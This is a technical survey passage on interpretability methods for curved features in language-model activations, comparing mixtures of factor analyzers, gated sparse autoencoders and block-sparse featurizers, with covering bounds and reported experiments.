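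A lemma in *Denoising data using convex relaxations* (2026) uses reach to limit the number of balls needed to cover a surface. Take a compact, twice continuously differentiable surface of dimension m, without an edge, with volume at most V and reach at least τ. Let N(3ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius 3ε that cover it, and let ω_m be the volume of the unit ball in m dimensions (2 for m = 1 and π for m = 2). Then

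$$N(3\varepsilon) \le \frac{V}{\omega_m\,\varepsilon^m} \qquad\text{if } \varepsilon \le \tau/4.$$

For a circle with ε = r/4, the bound allows up to 12 balls of radius 0.75r. Five are enough.

We can turn balls into charts by taking the tangent piece at the centre of each ball, much as Shaham, Cloninger and Coifman (2015), in *Provable approximation properties for deep neural networks*, do to build an atlas. Federer proved that a point on the surface at distance h from the centre lies at most h²/(2τ) from the tangent piece there. Setting h = 3ε and combining this with the lemma gives

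$$K \le \frac{V}{\omega_m}\left(\frac{9}{2\tau e}\right)^{m/2}, \qquad e \le \frac{9\tau}{32},$$

where e is now the largest error anywhere on the surface, not the average. The exponent is again m/2, and the constant depends on size and reach. For a circle and a largest error of 0.01r, the bound allows 66 tangent lines, while 23 are enough.

The lemma doesn't apply to a curve with two ends, such as the line of years from 1900 to 1999, but *On Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Compact Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^N$ with Boundary* (2021) has a similar bound for surfaces with edges. *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^n$* (2021) also gives lower bounds in terms of volume, dimension and reach, which hold because a small ball can contain only a limited amount of surface. These lower bounds apply to balls, not charts, because a chart can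 extend a long way where the surface is straight. Reach can also make the estimate for charts too high, since two nearly straight stretches that pass close together make the reach small without requiring more charts.

### One chart that contains the whole circle

So far, each chart has had as many axes as the feature has intrinsic dimensions. Each of these tangent charts covers only a short stretch of the feature, so it takes many to cover the whole feature. A spanning chart has enough axes to contain the whole feature. For example, a chart with two axes through the centre of a circle reconstructs the circle with zero error.

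A single Gaussian is a poor model of activations spread evenly around a circle of radius r. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the activations has variance r²/2 in each direction. Its density is highest at the centre of the circle, where there are no activations, and is e ≈ 2.7 times as high there as on the circle itself. About 63% of the points drawn from this Gaussian fall inside the circle, and only 15% land within 0.1r of it.

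Eight tangent components describe where the data lie much better than the single cloud does, even though their reconstruction error is higher. If each component matches the mean and variance of its own arc, the average log-likelihood per activation is at least 2.5 higher than for the single cloud, which corresponds to a density about twelve times as high.

With tangent charts, an interpreter can read the approximate position on the circle from the component's index and refine it with the local coordinate. A spanning chart puts all the days in one component, but the interpreter has to compute the angle from its two coordinates.

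The number of components needed to fit a circle depends on their rank q. A component of rank one can't contain a circle, so a good fit needs several. At rank two or higher, one component can span the circle, but several may still give a higher likelihood. Each of them then has a spare loading, which can follow the bend of its arc or some other variation, such as the strength of the feature.

Many curves fall between these cases. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but bends through about six dimensions. A component of rank three can't span that curve, but it can follow a longer stretch than a single tangent line. If a component's q axes follow the first q orders of bending, the remaining error grows as the length of the stretch to the power q + 1. Cutting the error to a hundredth then takes ten times as many components at rank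 one but about three times as many at rank three.

The components in *From Directions to Regions* have rank 10, so one component could span a circle, which needs only two loadings, and have eight left over. Checking how much of a given feature falls within one component would show whether the components span whole features or follow only parts of them.

Charts can be larger still if they don't have to be flat. *Semi-Supervised Manifold Learning with Complexity Decoupled Chart Autoencoders* (Schonsheck, Mahan and colleagues, 2022) requires only that a chart's coordinates identify each point in its region with limited distortion. It proves that the number of charts can then be much lower than a covering by small balls suggests. Three are enough for a circle, because any arc shorter than a semicircle can be projected onto a line without any two points overlapping. The paper's model then uses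 a neural network to bend the line back into an arc. A factor analyzer cannot do this because it reconstructs activations linearly.

### Noise and limited data

Activations scatter around a feature, so beyond some point adding charts helps little. If the noise around the circle has a standard deviation of 0.1r in every direction, four charts are already enough to make the error from curvature smaller than the noise. With 18 charts, each arc is so short that the spread of activations along it is only about as large as the noise. The local cloud is then nearly round, and it takes many activations to find its long axis reliably.

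Tyagi, Vural and Frossard (2012), in *Tangent Space Estimation for Smooth Embeddings of Riemannian Manifolds*, analyse how well PCA on a small neighbourhood recovers the tangent space. The neighbourhood must contain enough samples, but curvature limits its size. They also describe a parallel study of noisy data, in which including more points reduces the error from noise but increases the error from curvature. Noisy or scarce activations therefore favour fewer, larger charts.

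Projecting an activation onto a chart removes noise perpendicular to the feature, but it can't remove noise along the feature, which looks the same as a real change in the feature's value. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for autoencoders with several charts, trained on noisy points paired with clean ones. The error from perpendicular noise goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but noise along the surface adds a term to their error bound that more data does not remove.

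Even perpendicular noise can shift the local coordinate. On a circle of radius r, a point at angle θ from the middle of a chart has tangent coordinate r sin θ. If noise pushes the point outwards by a distance s, its coordinate becomes (r + s) sin θ, although its angle is the same. *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* (Hammond, 2026) shows that no straight coordinate can avoid this error in general, and that the error is proportional to the curvature, the size of the chart and the noise. Smaller charts reduce the error, so noise does not always favour larger ones.

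With limited data, adding pieces can increase the error on new points. Canas and colleagues give an extreme example with K-means, using two random samples from a 100-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The two samples are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to each other, and any new point is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to both. A single centre halfway between the samples has a squared error of about 1.5 on new points, while two centres placed on the samples have an error of about 2. In their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere, the error first fell and then rose as they added centres when the training set was small, but only fell when it was larger.

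The number of flat pieces can be chosen to balance the error from curvature against the error from limited data. With n samples, this gives a number proportional to n^(1/10) for a curve and n^(1/6) for a surface, so doubling the number of pieces on a curve would take about a thousand times as much data. These exponents come from upper bounds on the error, so the best number in practice may be much larger. Each mixture in *From Directions to Regions* was trained on 100 million activations, but those had to cover everything the model represents, so a single feature may appear in only a small share of them.

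### Where the charts go

Average reconstruction error is lowest when charts are closer together where the feature bends sharply and where there are many activations. The error formulas of Canas and colleagues imply that, along a curve with data density p and curvature κ, the density of charts should be proportional to (pκ²)^(1/5). Charts should therefore be twice as close together on a stretch with 32 times the data density, or on one that bends 5.7 times as sharply. For K-means centres, which have no axes, the density should be proportional to p^(1/3), which doesn't depend on curvature.

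Data density affects likelihood more than it affects reconstruction error, because likelihood depends on how well a mixture predicts both where activations lie along a chart and how far they are from it. Suppose part of a curve is nearly straight but its activations form a tight cluster for each word. One chart can reconstruct the whole stretch, but a separate component for each cluster gives a higher likelihood. When training starts from K-means, the centres are already near such clusters.

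A component on the cluster for "Wednesday" might then use its loadings for differences between the contexts in which the word appears, and have no axis that points towards Thursday. *From Directions to Regions* found a component like this for the word "National" in Llama-3.1-8B. One of its loadings promotes words such as "League" and "Football", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, larger mixtures had a greater share of such narrow components, but in Llama most components remained broad even when there were 32,000. Larger mixtures were also no more consistently useful for steering (changing a model's output by moving its activations). Adding components may therefore divide the same regions more finely without making the divisions more useful.

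Karygianni and Frossard (2012), in *Tangent-based manifold approximation with locally linear models*, use curvature directly to group samples. They start with each sample as its own group, estimate the tangent there, and merge neighbouring groups step by step, keeping the variation of tangents within each group small. For curves, they measure the difference between two tangents as the sine of the angle between them, so a long straight stretch becomes one group and a sharp bend becomes several. Two groups can merge only if they are connected in a graph that links each sample to its nearest neighbours. This prevents a single line from covering distant parts of a spiral, which happened with another method they illustrate. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on synthetic and real data. However, it needs reliable tangents at individual samples, which are hard to get from noisy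 activations.

### Counting the stored vectors

Each component stores one centre and q loadings, so a mixture of K components stores K(1 + q) vectors, each with the same number of entries as an activation. For the circle, the storage requirements are as follows.

| Description of the circle | Stored vectors | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One spanning chart | 3 | 0 |
| 4 tangent charts | 8 | 0.088r |
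| 8 tangent charts | 16 | 0.023r |
| 16 tangent charts | 32 | 0.006r |
| 80 centres without axes | 80 | 0.023r |

A mixture of 8,000 components of rank 10 stores 88,000 vectors, and one of 32,000 components stores 352,000. The smaller mixture therefore has eleven times as many vectors for rebuilding activations as a sparse autoencoder with 8,000 latents. A sparse autoencoder of the same size would have 88,000 latents.

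If we match the number of trained parameters instead, the mixture of 8,000 components corresponds to a sparse autoencoder with about 44,000 latents. A standard sparse autoencoder uses a second vector for each latent to compute the code, while a mixture computes its coordinates from the centres, loadings and noise variances it already has. The mixture is less flexible, because it normally uses a loading only together with the centre and other loadings of the same component. A sparse autoencoder can combine any of its directions, which helps when an activation carries several features at once, though it too may use several latents for one circle.

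A fair comparison also has to count how many numbers are used to describe each activation. When one component has nearly all the responsibility, the mixture describes an activation by the choice of component and ten local coordinates. *From Directions to Regions* treats this description as two parts, the centre and the combined local displacement, and compares them with the individual latents of published sparse autoencoders. Weighted by length, 96% of the mixture's parts were interpretable on average, compared with 29% for the sparse autoencoders.

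Some of that gap may come from how the comparison counts parts and judges their interpretability. It counts the ten loadings as one part but each active latent separately. For the local displacement, annotators judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours within the component shared a concept that distant points lacked. For the latents, a language model judged whether an existing description fitted the context. A stricter comparison would match the numbers of stored vectors and of coefficients used per activation, report both models' reconstruction error, and apply the same interpretability test to groups of latents and groups of loadings.

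## Dictionaries divided among gated experts

In a mixture of factor analyzers, the components themselves determine which one handles an activation. Another family of models learns a separate gate, which scores each of several experts and sends the activation to one or a few of them. Each expert is a small dictionary or autoencoder. The best-known of these models was built to save computation, so we can't assume that its experts are charts.

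*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of gated experts to the adaptive mixtures of local experts of Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton (1991), who trained several networks to each handle a different part of the input space. Builders of language models later used gates to add parameters with little extra computation, since a model can store many experts but run only a few per token. In 2022, Fedus and colleagues simplified the design to one expert per token and called it the Switch layer. The Switch SAE applies that layer to sparse autoencoders.

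### How a Switch SAE works

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of its code and sets the rest to zero. It has to compute every entry to find the largest ones. With 24,576 latents and 768-dimensional activations, this takes about 19 million multiplications per activation, even if k is only 32. A Switch SAE divides the latents among N experts and computes only one expert's entries for each activation.

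The gate first turns the activation x into N probabilities,

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{gate}})\big).$$

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks the expert i with the highest probability, and that expert computes a sparse code and a reconstruction:

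$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_i^{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = p_i(x)\,W_i^{\text{dec}}z + b.$$

The vector b is an offset that all experts share. The factor p_i(x) lets gradient descent train the gate. Small changes to the gate's parameters usually don't change which expert has the highest score, so the selection alone provides no useful gradient. Multiplying by the probability makes the error depend smoothly on those parameters. It also shortens the output, so the expert in the example has to produce a vector about 1.5 times the correct length to compensate.

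Left alone, a gate may send most activations to a few experts. Training therefore adds a load-balancing term,

$$L_{\text{aux}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_iP_i ,$$

where f_i is the share of a batch that goes to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the gate gives it. If every expert gets an equal share, the term equals one. If all activations go to one expert with near certainty, it is close to N. Mudide and colleagues add αd times this term to the squared error, where d is the length of an activation, and recommend α = 3, though their results did not depend much on the value.

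### Equal compute and equal width

Mudide and colleagues trained their models on about 820 million activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compared Switch SAEs with ordinary ones in two ways, and the results differed.

At equal compute, each expert had as many latents as the whole TopK SAE (24,576), so a model with eight experts had eight times as many in total. These Switch SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the TopK SAE at every sparsity tested. They also preserved more of GPT-2's performance when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. In separate runs with 32 active latents, a Switch SAE could often match a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute.

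At equal width, the experts split 24,576 latents, so with 128 experts each has 192. The Switch SAEs now did consistently worse than the TopK SAE, though the gap in error narrowed as the dictionaries grew. They still mostly did better than two older designs. They also used much less compute. Mudide and colleagues report a reduction of up to 128-fold, but the gate has to score all 128 experts, and counting that work makes the reduction in the encoding step about 77-fold.

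Mudide and colleagues attribute the gap to duplicate latents. Only one expert is active at a time, so if a common property, such as being inside a quotation, occurs with almost everything else, each expert that handles quoted text needs its own latent for it. To count duplicates, they looked for latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. The TopK SAEs had essentially none, while in the Switch SAEs the share rose to between 5 and 10%, and was lower when more latents were active. The average similarity between experts suggests moderate specialization. In a model with 16 experts, for example, one expert's latents had little in common with those of most others.

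This count misses the more important way experts can divide a curved feature, which is for each to cover part of the curve. Two latents that point at neighbouring days on the ideal weekday circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.62, so a gate could divide the circle between two experts without producing any duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues found that co-activation is a better guide than similar directions to which latents tile the same curve. But latents in different experts of a Switch SAE are never active on the same activation, so co-activation can't link the parts of a curve that crosses from one expert to another.

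### Activating several experts at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, changed the gate to select two or more experts. Their model, the Scale SAE, pools the selected experts' latents and keeps the k largest entries overall. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by their gate probabilities. A latent for quoted text can now stay in one expert and combine with latents from another, so there is less reason to copy it.

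They also changed how each expert stores its encoder, the matrix that computes the code. If w̄ is the average of an expert's encoder vectors, the model replaces each vector w by

$$w' = \bar w + (1+\omega)(w-\bar w),$$

and learns ω along with everything else. Take the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Their average is (1, 0), and with ω = 1 they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. In training, ω always settled at a positive value. The change does not enlarge the set of possible encoders, since an ordinary expert could learn the stretched vectors directly, so any benefit has to come from making good encoders easier to find.

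On the same layer of GPT-2, Xu and colleagues compared models that each compute 768 latents per activation. With 32 to 128 active latents, the Scale SAE's squared error was 37 to 43% lower than that of the next-best model. They also report that the Scale SAE has 99% less redundancy than earlier gated SAEs. On biomedical questions, however, replacing GPT-2's activations with the Scale SAE's reconstructions preserved about as much of its performance as using the TopK SAE's, despite their lower error.

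Most of the improvement came from activating two experts instead of one. Models with one active expert had high error and trained unstably, and activating more than two helped little. With 16 active experts and very few active latents, the error rose sharply, but stretching the encoder vectors corrected most of the increase.

Mudide and colleagues found that a Switch SAE beats a TopK SAE at equal compute, but Xu and colleagues later found that it does not, even with 32 times as many latents. The difference in expert size may explain the conflict. Each expert had 24,576 latents in Mudide et al.'s comparison but only 768 in Xu et al.'s, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. Unstable training of single-expert models could also have contributed.

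Neither result shows what happens to curves. Lower redundancy means fewer near-copies, so a model that gives each expert a different stretch of one curve would still score well.

### SMixAE and the low-dimensional expert

Each expert described so far is a dictionary of single directions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that such dictionaries must split any feature with two or more dimensions into several latents. Francel's SMixAE (2026), which is meant to find curved features in language models without labels, instead gives each expert a multi-dimensional unit.

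Each SMixAE expert compresses the activation into a bottleneck code of only a few numbers. The length (norm) of this code serves as the expert's score, so there is no separate gate. The model ranks the scores across a batch of activations and keeps the largest. The number of experts used can therefore vary between activations, while the average stays fixed. A decoder shared by all experts reconstructs the activation from the codes that were kept.

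Scoring an expert by the norm of its coordinates works well for a circular feature such as the day of the week. If the two coordinates are r cos θ and r sin θ, their norm is r at every angle, so the expert's score is the same for Monday as for Thursday. The norm can then indicate how strongly the weekday feature is present, while the two coordinates indicate the day. An ordinary latent points in one direction, so its entry falls as the activation turns away from that direction.

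SMixAE weakens this advantage by setting negative numbers in the code to zero. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues point out in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that this confines each expert to a cone. An expert with two coordinates can only add positive amounts of two directions, so it covers only a wedge of the plane. A circle around the origin needs at least three directions, or a code that can go negative. Francel had already noted that SMixAE does poorly on synthetic sums of known shapes, and in tests by Fel and colleagues it recovered about 71% of each shape's variance.

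Features differ in how many dimensions they span, so choosing the size of the bottleneck is another problem. Fel and colleagues examined this problem in a related model, which groups the directions of a sparse autoencoder into blocks and selects whole blocks by their norm. When they trained it on DINOv3, a vision model, with up to 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used only about three on average. Spare dimensions may therefore do little harm. Offering blocks of several sizes at once seems to work worse. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that features settle into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stay there.

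### When an expert is a chart

An expert can serve as a chart if the activations it receives form one connected region, its code has few dimensions, and its coordinates change smoothly across that region. The designs above meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Each expert in the Switch SAE covers a connected region of activation space. The gate compares scores that are linear in the activation, so the border between two experts is flat. Each expert's region is therefore convex, meaning the straight line between any two activations in the region stays inside it. But a convex region can still contain separate pieces of a curve. For example, a strip across the middle of the weekday circle might include Monday at one end and Thursday and Friday at the other, but none of the days between.

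When the gate selects several experts, an expert's region is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Along a straight line, an expert may be among the top two, drop out where two others score higher, and return where one of them scores lower again. Mixtures of factor analyzers do not guarantee convex regions either. In the earlier example with a horizontal component A and a vertical component B, B has the higher responsibility along the upper part of its axis, A has it where the axes cross, and B has it again below. B's region therefore has two parts, although few of the activations that B generates fall in the lower part, which begins more than two standard deviations from B's centre.

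A Switch SAE's code is not low-dimensional in the relevant sense, because each expert covers many flat pieces. An expert with 192 latents, of which 32 are active at a time, has more than 10³⁶ possible active sets, and each set gives a different piece with up to 32 dimensions. Knowing which expert handled an activation therefore doesn't help much in identifying its piece. By contrast, a rank-10 factor analyzer has one piece with ten axes, and SMixAE is low-dimensional by design.

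TopK codes also have trouble producing smooth coordinates. As an activation moves along a curve, one latent's value falls while another's rises. If they cross at 0.8 and only one can stay in the top k, the first latent's entry in the code drops from 0.8 to zero and the second's jumps from zero to 0.8. This can happen many times inside one expert's region. A factor analyzer's local coordinates are a linear function of the activation, so they don't jump until another component takes over. In SMixAE, setting negative numbers to zero can create a kink in a coordinate but not a jump, so an expert's coordinates stay continuous while it remains selected.

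By these tests, the expert of a Switch or Scale SAE is a dictionary for part of the activation space, and any charts would have to be found inside it. A SMixAE expert is closer to a chart. It is selected when its code is long, so its region leaves out activations near its zero point. If an expert had two coordinates that could take either sign, its region would be a plane with a disc removed from the middle. That region could contain the whole weekday circle, which would make the expert more like the spanning charts of the previous section than a short tangent piece. SMixAE's coordinates are one-sided, so its experts cover only part of that region.

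### Gates that save compute and gates that follow geometry

The Switch SAE's gate is meant to save computation, and its load-balancing term serves that purpose by favoring equal shares among the experts. The shape of the activations doesn't require equal shares. With 64 experts and a gate that is confident in its choices, the term rises from 1 to about 16 if one expert receives half of all activations and the others share the rest equally. It rises only to 1.02 if one expert receives nothing and the others share equally. The term therefore mainly penalizes overloaded experts, so the gate has to divide crowded regions whether they are curved, flat or a single tight cluster. In a mixture of factor analyzers, by contrast, one component may cover a tenth of the activations and another a thousandth.

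A gate built for speed can still learn some of the geometry of the activations, because sending similar activations to the same expert lowers the reconstruction error. Two results fit this. The experts specialized moderately, and at equal width the Switch SAEs did best when few latents were active. Mudide and colleagues, who reported both results, suggest that the latents that matter most for a given activation may tend to lie in the same cluster.

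Other gates are designed to separate groups in the data. To work out who is speaking when, *Towards Unsupervised Speaker Diarization System for Multilingual Telephone Calls* (2024) uses one sparse autoencoder for each speaker and a gate that assigns each input to one of them. The gate's assignments are themselves the result. But speakers are separate clusters, and a gate that separates clusters well may not divide a continuous curve at sensible places. *From Directions to Regions* comes closer to following geometry, because its assignments depend partly on the directions in which nearby activations vary.

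Gates can also help make a network easier to interpret, but an experiment in *Mixture of Wide Experts* by Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) suggests that the gate alone contributes little to this. They built the experts into the language model itself. In each layer, a gate selects 38 of 768 small networks, and each selected network reads the whole activation but writes to only one coordinate of the layer's output. For comparison, they also trained a model with the standard design, in which every selected expert writes to all the coordinates.

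To score readability, a language model described each coordinate from passages where its value was high, then tested the description on new passages. The score measures how much better a description fits its own coordinate than others. The design with separate outputs scored 0.523, a model without experts 0.375, and the standard design 0.268. The standard design predicted text best, so its experts were useful to the model, and it selected the same number of experts from the same total as the design with separate outputs. This suggests that the difference in readability comes from where the experts write their outputs. The same caution applies to using any gated dictionary for charts, since a gate that divides the inputs sensibly does not by itself give each expert a few readable coordinates.

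## Choosing one piece or adding several

A mixture of factor analyzers generates each activation from a single component, but a language model often has to represent several things about a token at once. This is the most serious structural objection to using mixtures for curved features. For example, in a sentence about a meeting on a Monday in March, one activation may carry both a point on the weekday circle and a point on a similar circle of months. If the network adds these two points, neither a weekday component nor a month component accounts for the sum.

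### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues define a model in which several curved features contribute to one activation:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here 𝓜_i is the curve or surface of feature i, m_i is the point on it that fits the current input, and S is the small set of features present. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds. The name is confusing because "mixture" means a sum here, but a choice among components in a mixture of factor analyzers. If every 𝓜_i is a single direction with a variable strength, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

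The Minkowski sum of several shapes is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each shape. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal line segment and a vertical one is a filled rectangle. If weekdays lie on one circle and months on another, and the circles are in perpendicular planes, their Minkowski sum is a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in four dimensions, with one point for every pair of a weekday and a month. A mixture with some components for weekdays and others for months covers the two circles, but activations that carry both features lie on the torus.

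### Counting the joint pieces

Suppose seven charts cover the weekday circle and twelve cover the circle of months. A mixture with equally short pieces needs a chart for each combination, such as Monday in March, which makes 7 × 12 = 84 charts. An additive model can pick one weekday chart and one month chart and add their outputs, so it needs only 7 + 12 = 19. With three features of ten charts each, the mixture needs 1,000 charts and the additive model needs 30.

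The gap widens as the required accuracy increases, because a joint surface has more intrinsic dimensions than each of the curves that form it. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original value takes 10,000 times as many charts on the joint surface of four curves, but only ten times as many per curve in an additive model.

Joint charts are also harder to interpret. Monday now appears in twelve charts, one for each month, and the mixture doesn't indicate that these charts are related. Each joint chart has one direction for the day and one for the month, but its loadings can be any rotation of these two, so a single loading may mix day and month.

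Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for models that rebuild activations as weighted averages of stored points. Suppose the month part of every activation has length at least δ and is perpendicular to the weekday plane. If the stored points cover the joint surface to within ε, each lies at least δ − ε from the weekday circle, so they describe combinations of weekday and month and do not trace the weekday circle. The result requires the month to always be present, because the bound vanishes if δ is zero.

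Fewer than 84 components can be enough if each has spare loadings. For example, seven components could each use one loading to follow the week and two to span the whole plane of months. This takes 28 stored vectors, compared with 252 for the 84 joint charts and 38 for the 19 separate ones. However, it stores the plane of months seven times and does not divide the months into pieces.

A component's spare loadings are not enough when different activations contain different sets of features. If any four of 128 features can be present at a time, 10,668,000 sets are possible. Even if one component could span all four features in a set, a mixture would need millions of components to cover every set.

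### Why soft responsibilities do not add features

A mixture can divide responsibility for an activation between components, which may look like representing two features at once. Suppose the weekday plane occupies the first two of four coordinates and the month plane the last two. Monday contributes (2, 0, 0, 0) and March contributes (0, 0, 2, 0), so the activation is their sum, (2, 0, 2, 0).

Suppose the mixture has one component spanning each plane, with both centres at zero and the same variances. Ignoring the slight shrinkage of the posterior mean, the weekday component reconstructs the activation as (2, 0, 0, 0) and the month component as (0, 0, 2, 0). Both fit equally well, so each has a responsibility of 0.5. The weighted average is (1, 0, 1, 0), which has both features at half strength. With four features and equal responsibilities, each would appear at quarter strength.

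This happens because responsibilities are probabilities for competing explanations. A responsibility of 0.5 for the weekday component means an even chance that this component alone produced the activation. An activation halfway between the charts for Wednesday and Thursday may also get two responsibilities of 0.5. Averaging works here because both charts rebuild nearly the same point. But the responsibilities alone do not distinguish an uncertain position on one feature from the presence of two features.

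Fel and colleagues state that no weighted average of this kind reaches the sum. This depends on each component rebuilding its own part at the correct length. A decoder that doubled the local coordinates would get the right answer in the example, but the posterior mean does not double them, and the decoder would first need the number of features present. In a separate comparison, they found that keeping only one component per activation hardly changed the mixture's R², so the soft weights contributed little to its reconstructions.

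### Block-sparse featurizers

The alternative that Fel and colleagues propose, the block-sparse featurizer, uses multi-dimensional pieces but adds several of them. It divides its directions into blocks, and the rows of a matrix D_g are the directions in block g. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g ,$$

where z_g holds the activation's coordinates in block g and S is the set of active blocks. As with SMixAE's codes, the length of z_g gives the feature's strength and its direction gives the position.

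A block has no centre, so its flat piece passes through the origin and is closer to a spanning chart than to a short tangent piece. Weekdays and months would need one block each, with two directions per block, or four stored vectors in total. The disadvantage is that each feature needs a block with as many directions as the feature's span has dimensions, which is about six for the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

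The model has three versions. The vanilla version learns separate matrices for computing the code and for rebuilding the activation, and keeps the k blocks with the longest codes. The Grassmannian version also keeps k blocks, but the directions within a block are perpendicular, and it uses the same matrix for both steps, apart from one overall scale. The group lasso version shortens every block's code by a learned amount and drops any block whose code is shorter than that amount. If the amount is 1, the code (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.6, 0.3) becomes zero.

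Fel and colleagues derive the idea of selecting whole blocks from a probabilistic model. Each block is active with probability π, independently of the others. The coordinates of an active block are spread evenly over a ball B_R of radius R, and the activation includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable code then minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

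This penalty counts blocks, while a sparse autoencoder's penalty counts individual latents. A sparse autoencoder therefore incurs a smaller penalty when it approximates a short stretch of a curve with one latent than when it uses every direction in the curve's plane. A mixture of factor analyzers is like this model with exactly one block active, except that its pieces also have centres.

### A test with known features

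To find out which models recover the individual features from a sum, Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They created 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and rolled-up sheets. They placed each shape in a random subspace and scaled them all to the same average size. The shapes would need about 240 dimensions in total to stay separate, so they have to share directions.

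Each activation was the sum of points on four randomly chosen features, with no added noise. The training set had 300,000 activations and the test set had 100,000.

They matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then used this block alone to rebuild the feature's contribution to each activation. The score is the share of that contribution's variance that the block explained (R²). A sparse autoencoder has no blocks, so they used its best-fitting latents instead, as many as the feature's span dimension. For an upper limit, they also scored an oracle that is given the features present and their subspaces and only has to find the coordinates. The table gives the average R² per feature.

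| Model | Original | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The mixture also rebuilt whole activations poorly, with an R² that levelled off near 0.47. This may be because it divided responsibility among features, as in the earlier arithmetic. A mixture with one component per feature that divided responsibility evenly among the four features present would rebuild each at a quarter of its strength. The error would be three quarters of the activation's length, which gives an R² of 1 − (3/4)², or about 0.44. This is only roughly equal to the measured value, perhaps because the trained components divided responsibility less evenly.

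Fel and colleagues changed SMixAE to allow negative coordinates, which it normally sets to zero, and to select a fixed number of experts for each activation instead of ranking experts across a batch. With these changes, SMixAE selects its pieces the same way as the vanilla block-sparse featurizer.

They kept the subspaces the mixture's components had learned but discarded the responsibilities. They then chose the few subspaces that best fitted each activation and solved for all their coordinates together, so that the outputs added up to the activation. The increase from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that the mixture had learned useful subspaces for individual features even though no feature appeared alone in its training data. The procedure can also include brief further training as a block-sparse model, which may account for some of the improvement.

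Fel and colleagues call this additive decoding a heuristic because it contradicts the model that produced the subspaces. The mixture assumes that one component generates each activation, and its likelihood and responsibilities follow from that assumption. Adding several components after fitting gives better reconstructions, but the result is no longer an inference about how the data arose. A consistent version would need a new probabilistic model in which several factor analyzers are active at once, which they leave for future work.

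*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* repeats the comparison with sparse autoencoders on a very similar data set. The Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer scored 0.77, against 0.36 for a sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training, by which ones were active together, raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When certain features tended to occur together, the grouped scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the block-sparse score stayed at 0.77. The block-sparse featurizer therefore still scores higher, but its advantage is smaller when the autoencoder's latents are grouped.

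Both experiments set the number of active blocks to four, the true number of features in each activation. When the second group allowed eight, no block recovered a feature on its own. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, and it probably varies from token to token.

### Are real activations sums?

The test favored models that add several pieces, because its data were constructed as sums. A mixture, which chooses one piece, would have had the advantage if the activations had come from separate local clouds. The test shows how a mixture fails on additive data, but not whether a language model's activations are additive.

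The people who proposed the additive model are cautious about this too. Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues, who ran their experiments on vision models, suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that block sparsity is unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere.

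Their results on the vision model DINOv3 support blocks over single directions, but they don't test whether the activations are sums, because both models being compared are additive. Blocks described the activations in fewer bits than individual directions did, partly because naming the active blocks takes less information. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits.

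Some evidence from a language model supports adding several pieces. Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of factor analyzers and a range of sparse autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The mixture explained about 55% of the variance, while nearly all the autoencoders explained between 84 and 89%. This suggests that a single component misses much of the structure. However, many of the autoencoders used 64 or more latents per activation, and a code that combines so many directions from tens of thousands will also fit some noise. Mixture training also maximizes likelihood rather than explained variance.

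Mixtures have done well on causal tests, which check whether changing part of an activation changes the model's answer as predicted. In *From Directions to Regions*, mixtures beat sparse autoencoders in all eight settings of one benchmark. This result shows that a mixture's parts are useful for controlling answers, but not that each activation has only one part. Training on the benchmark's own examples also made the task easier for mixtures, because a narrow set of prompts contains fewer combinations of features than general text.

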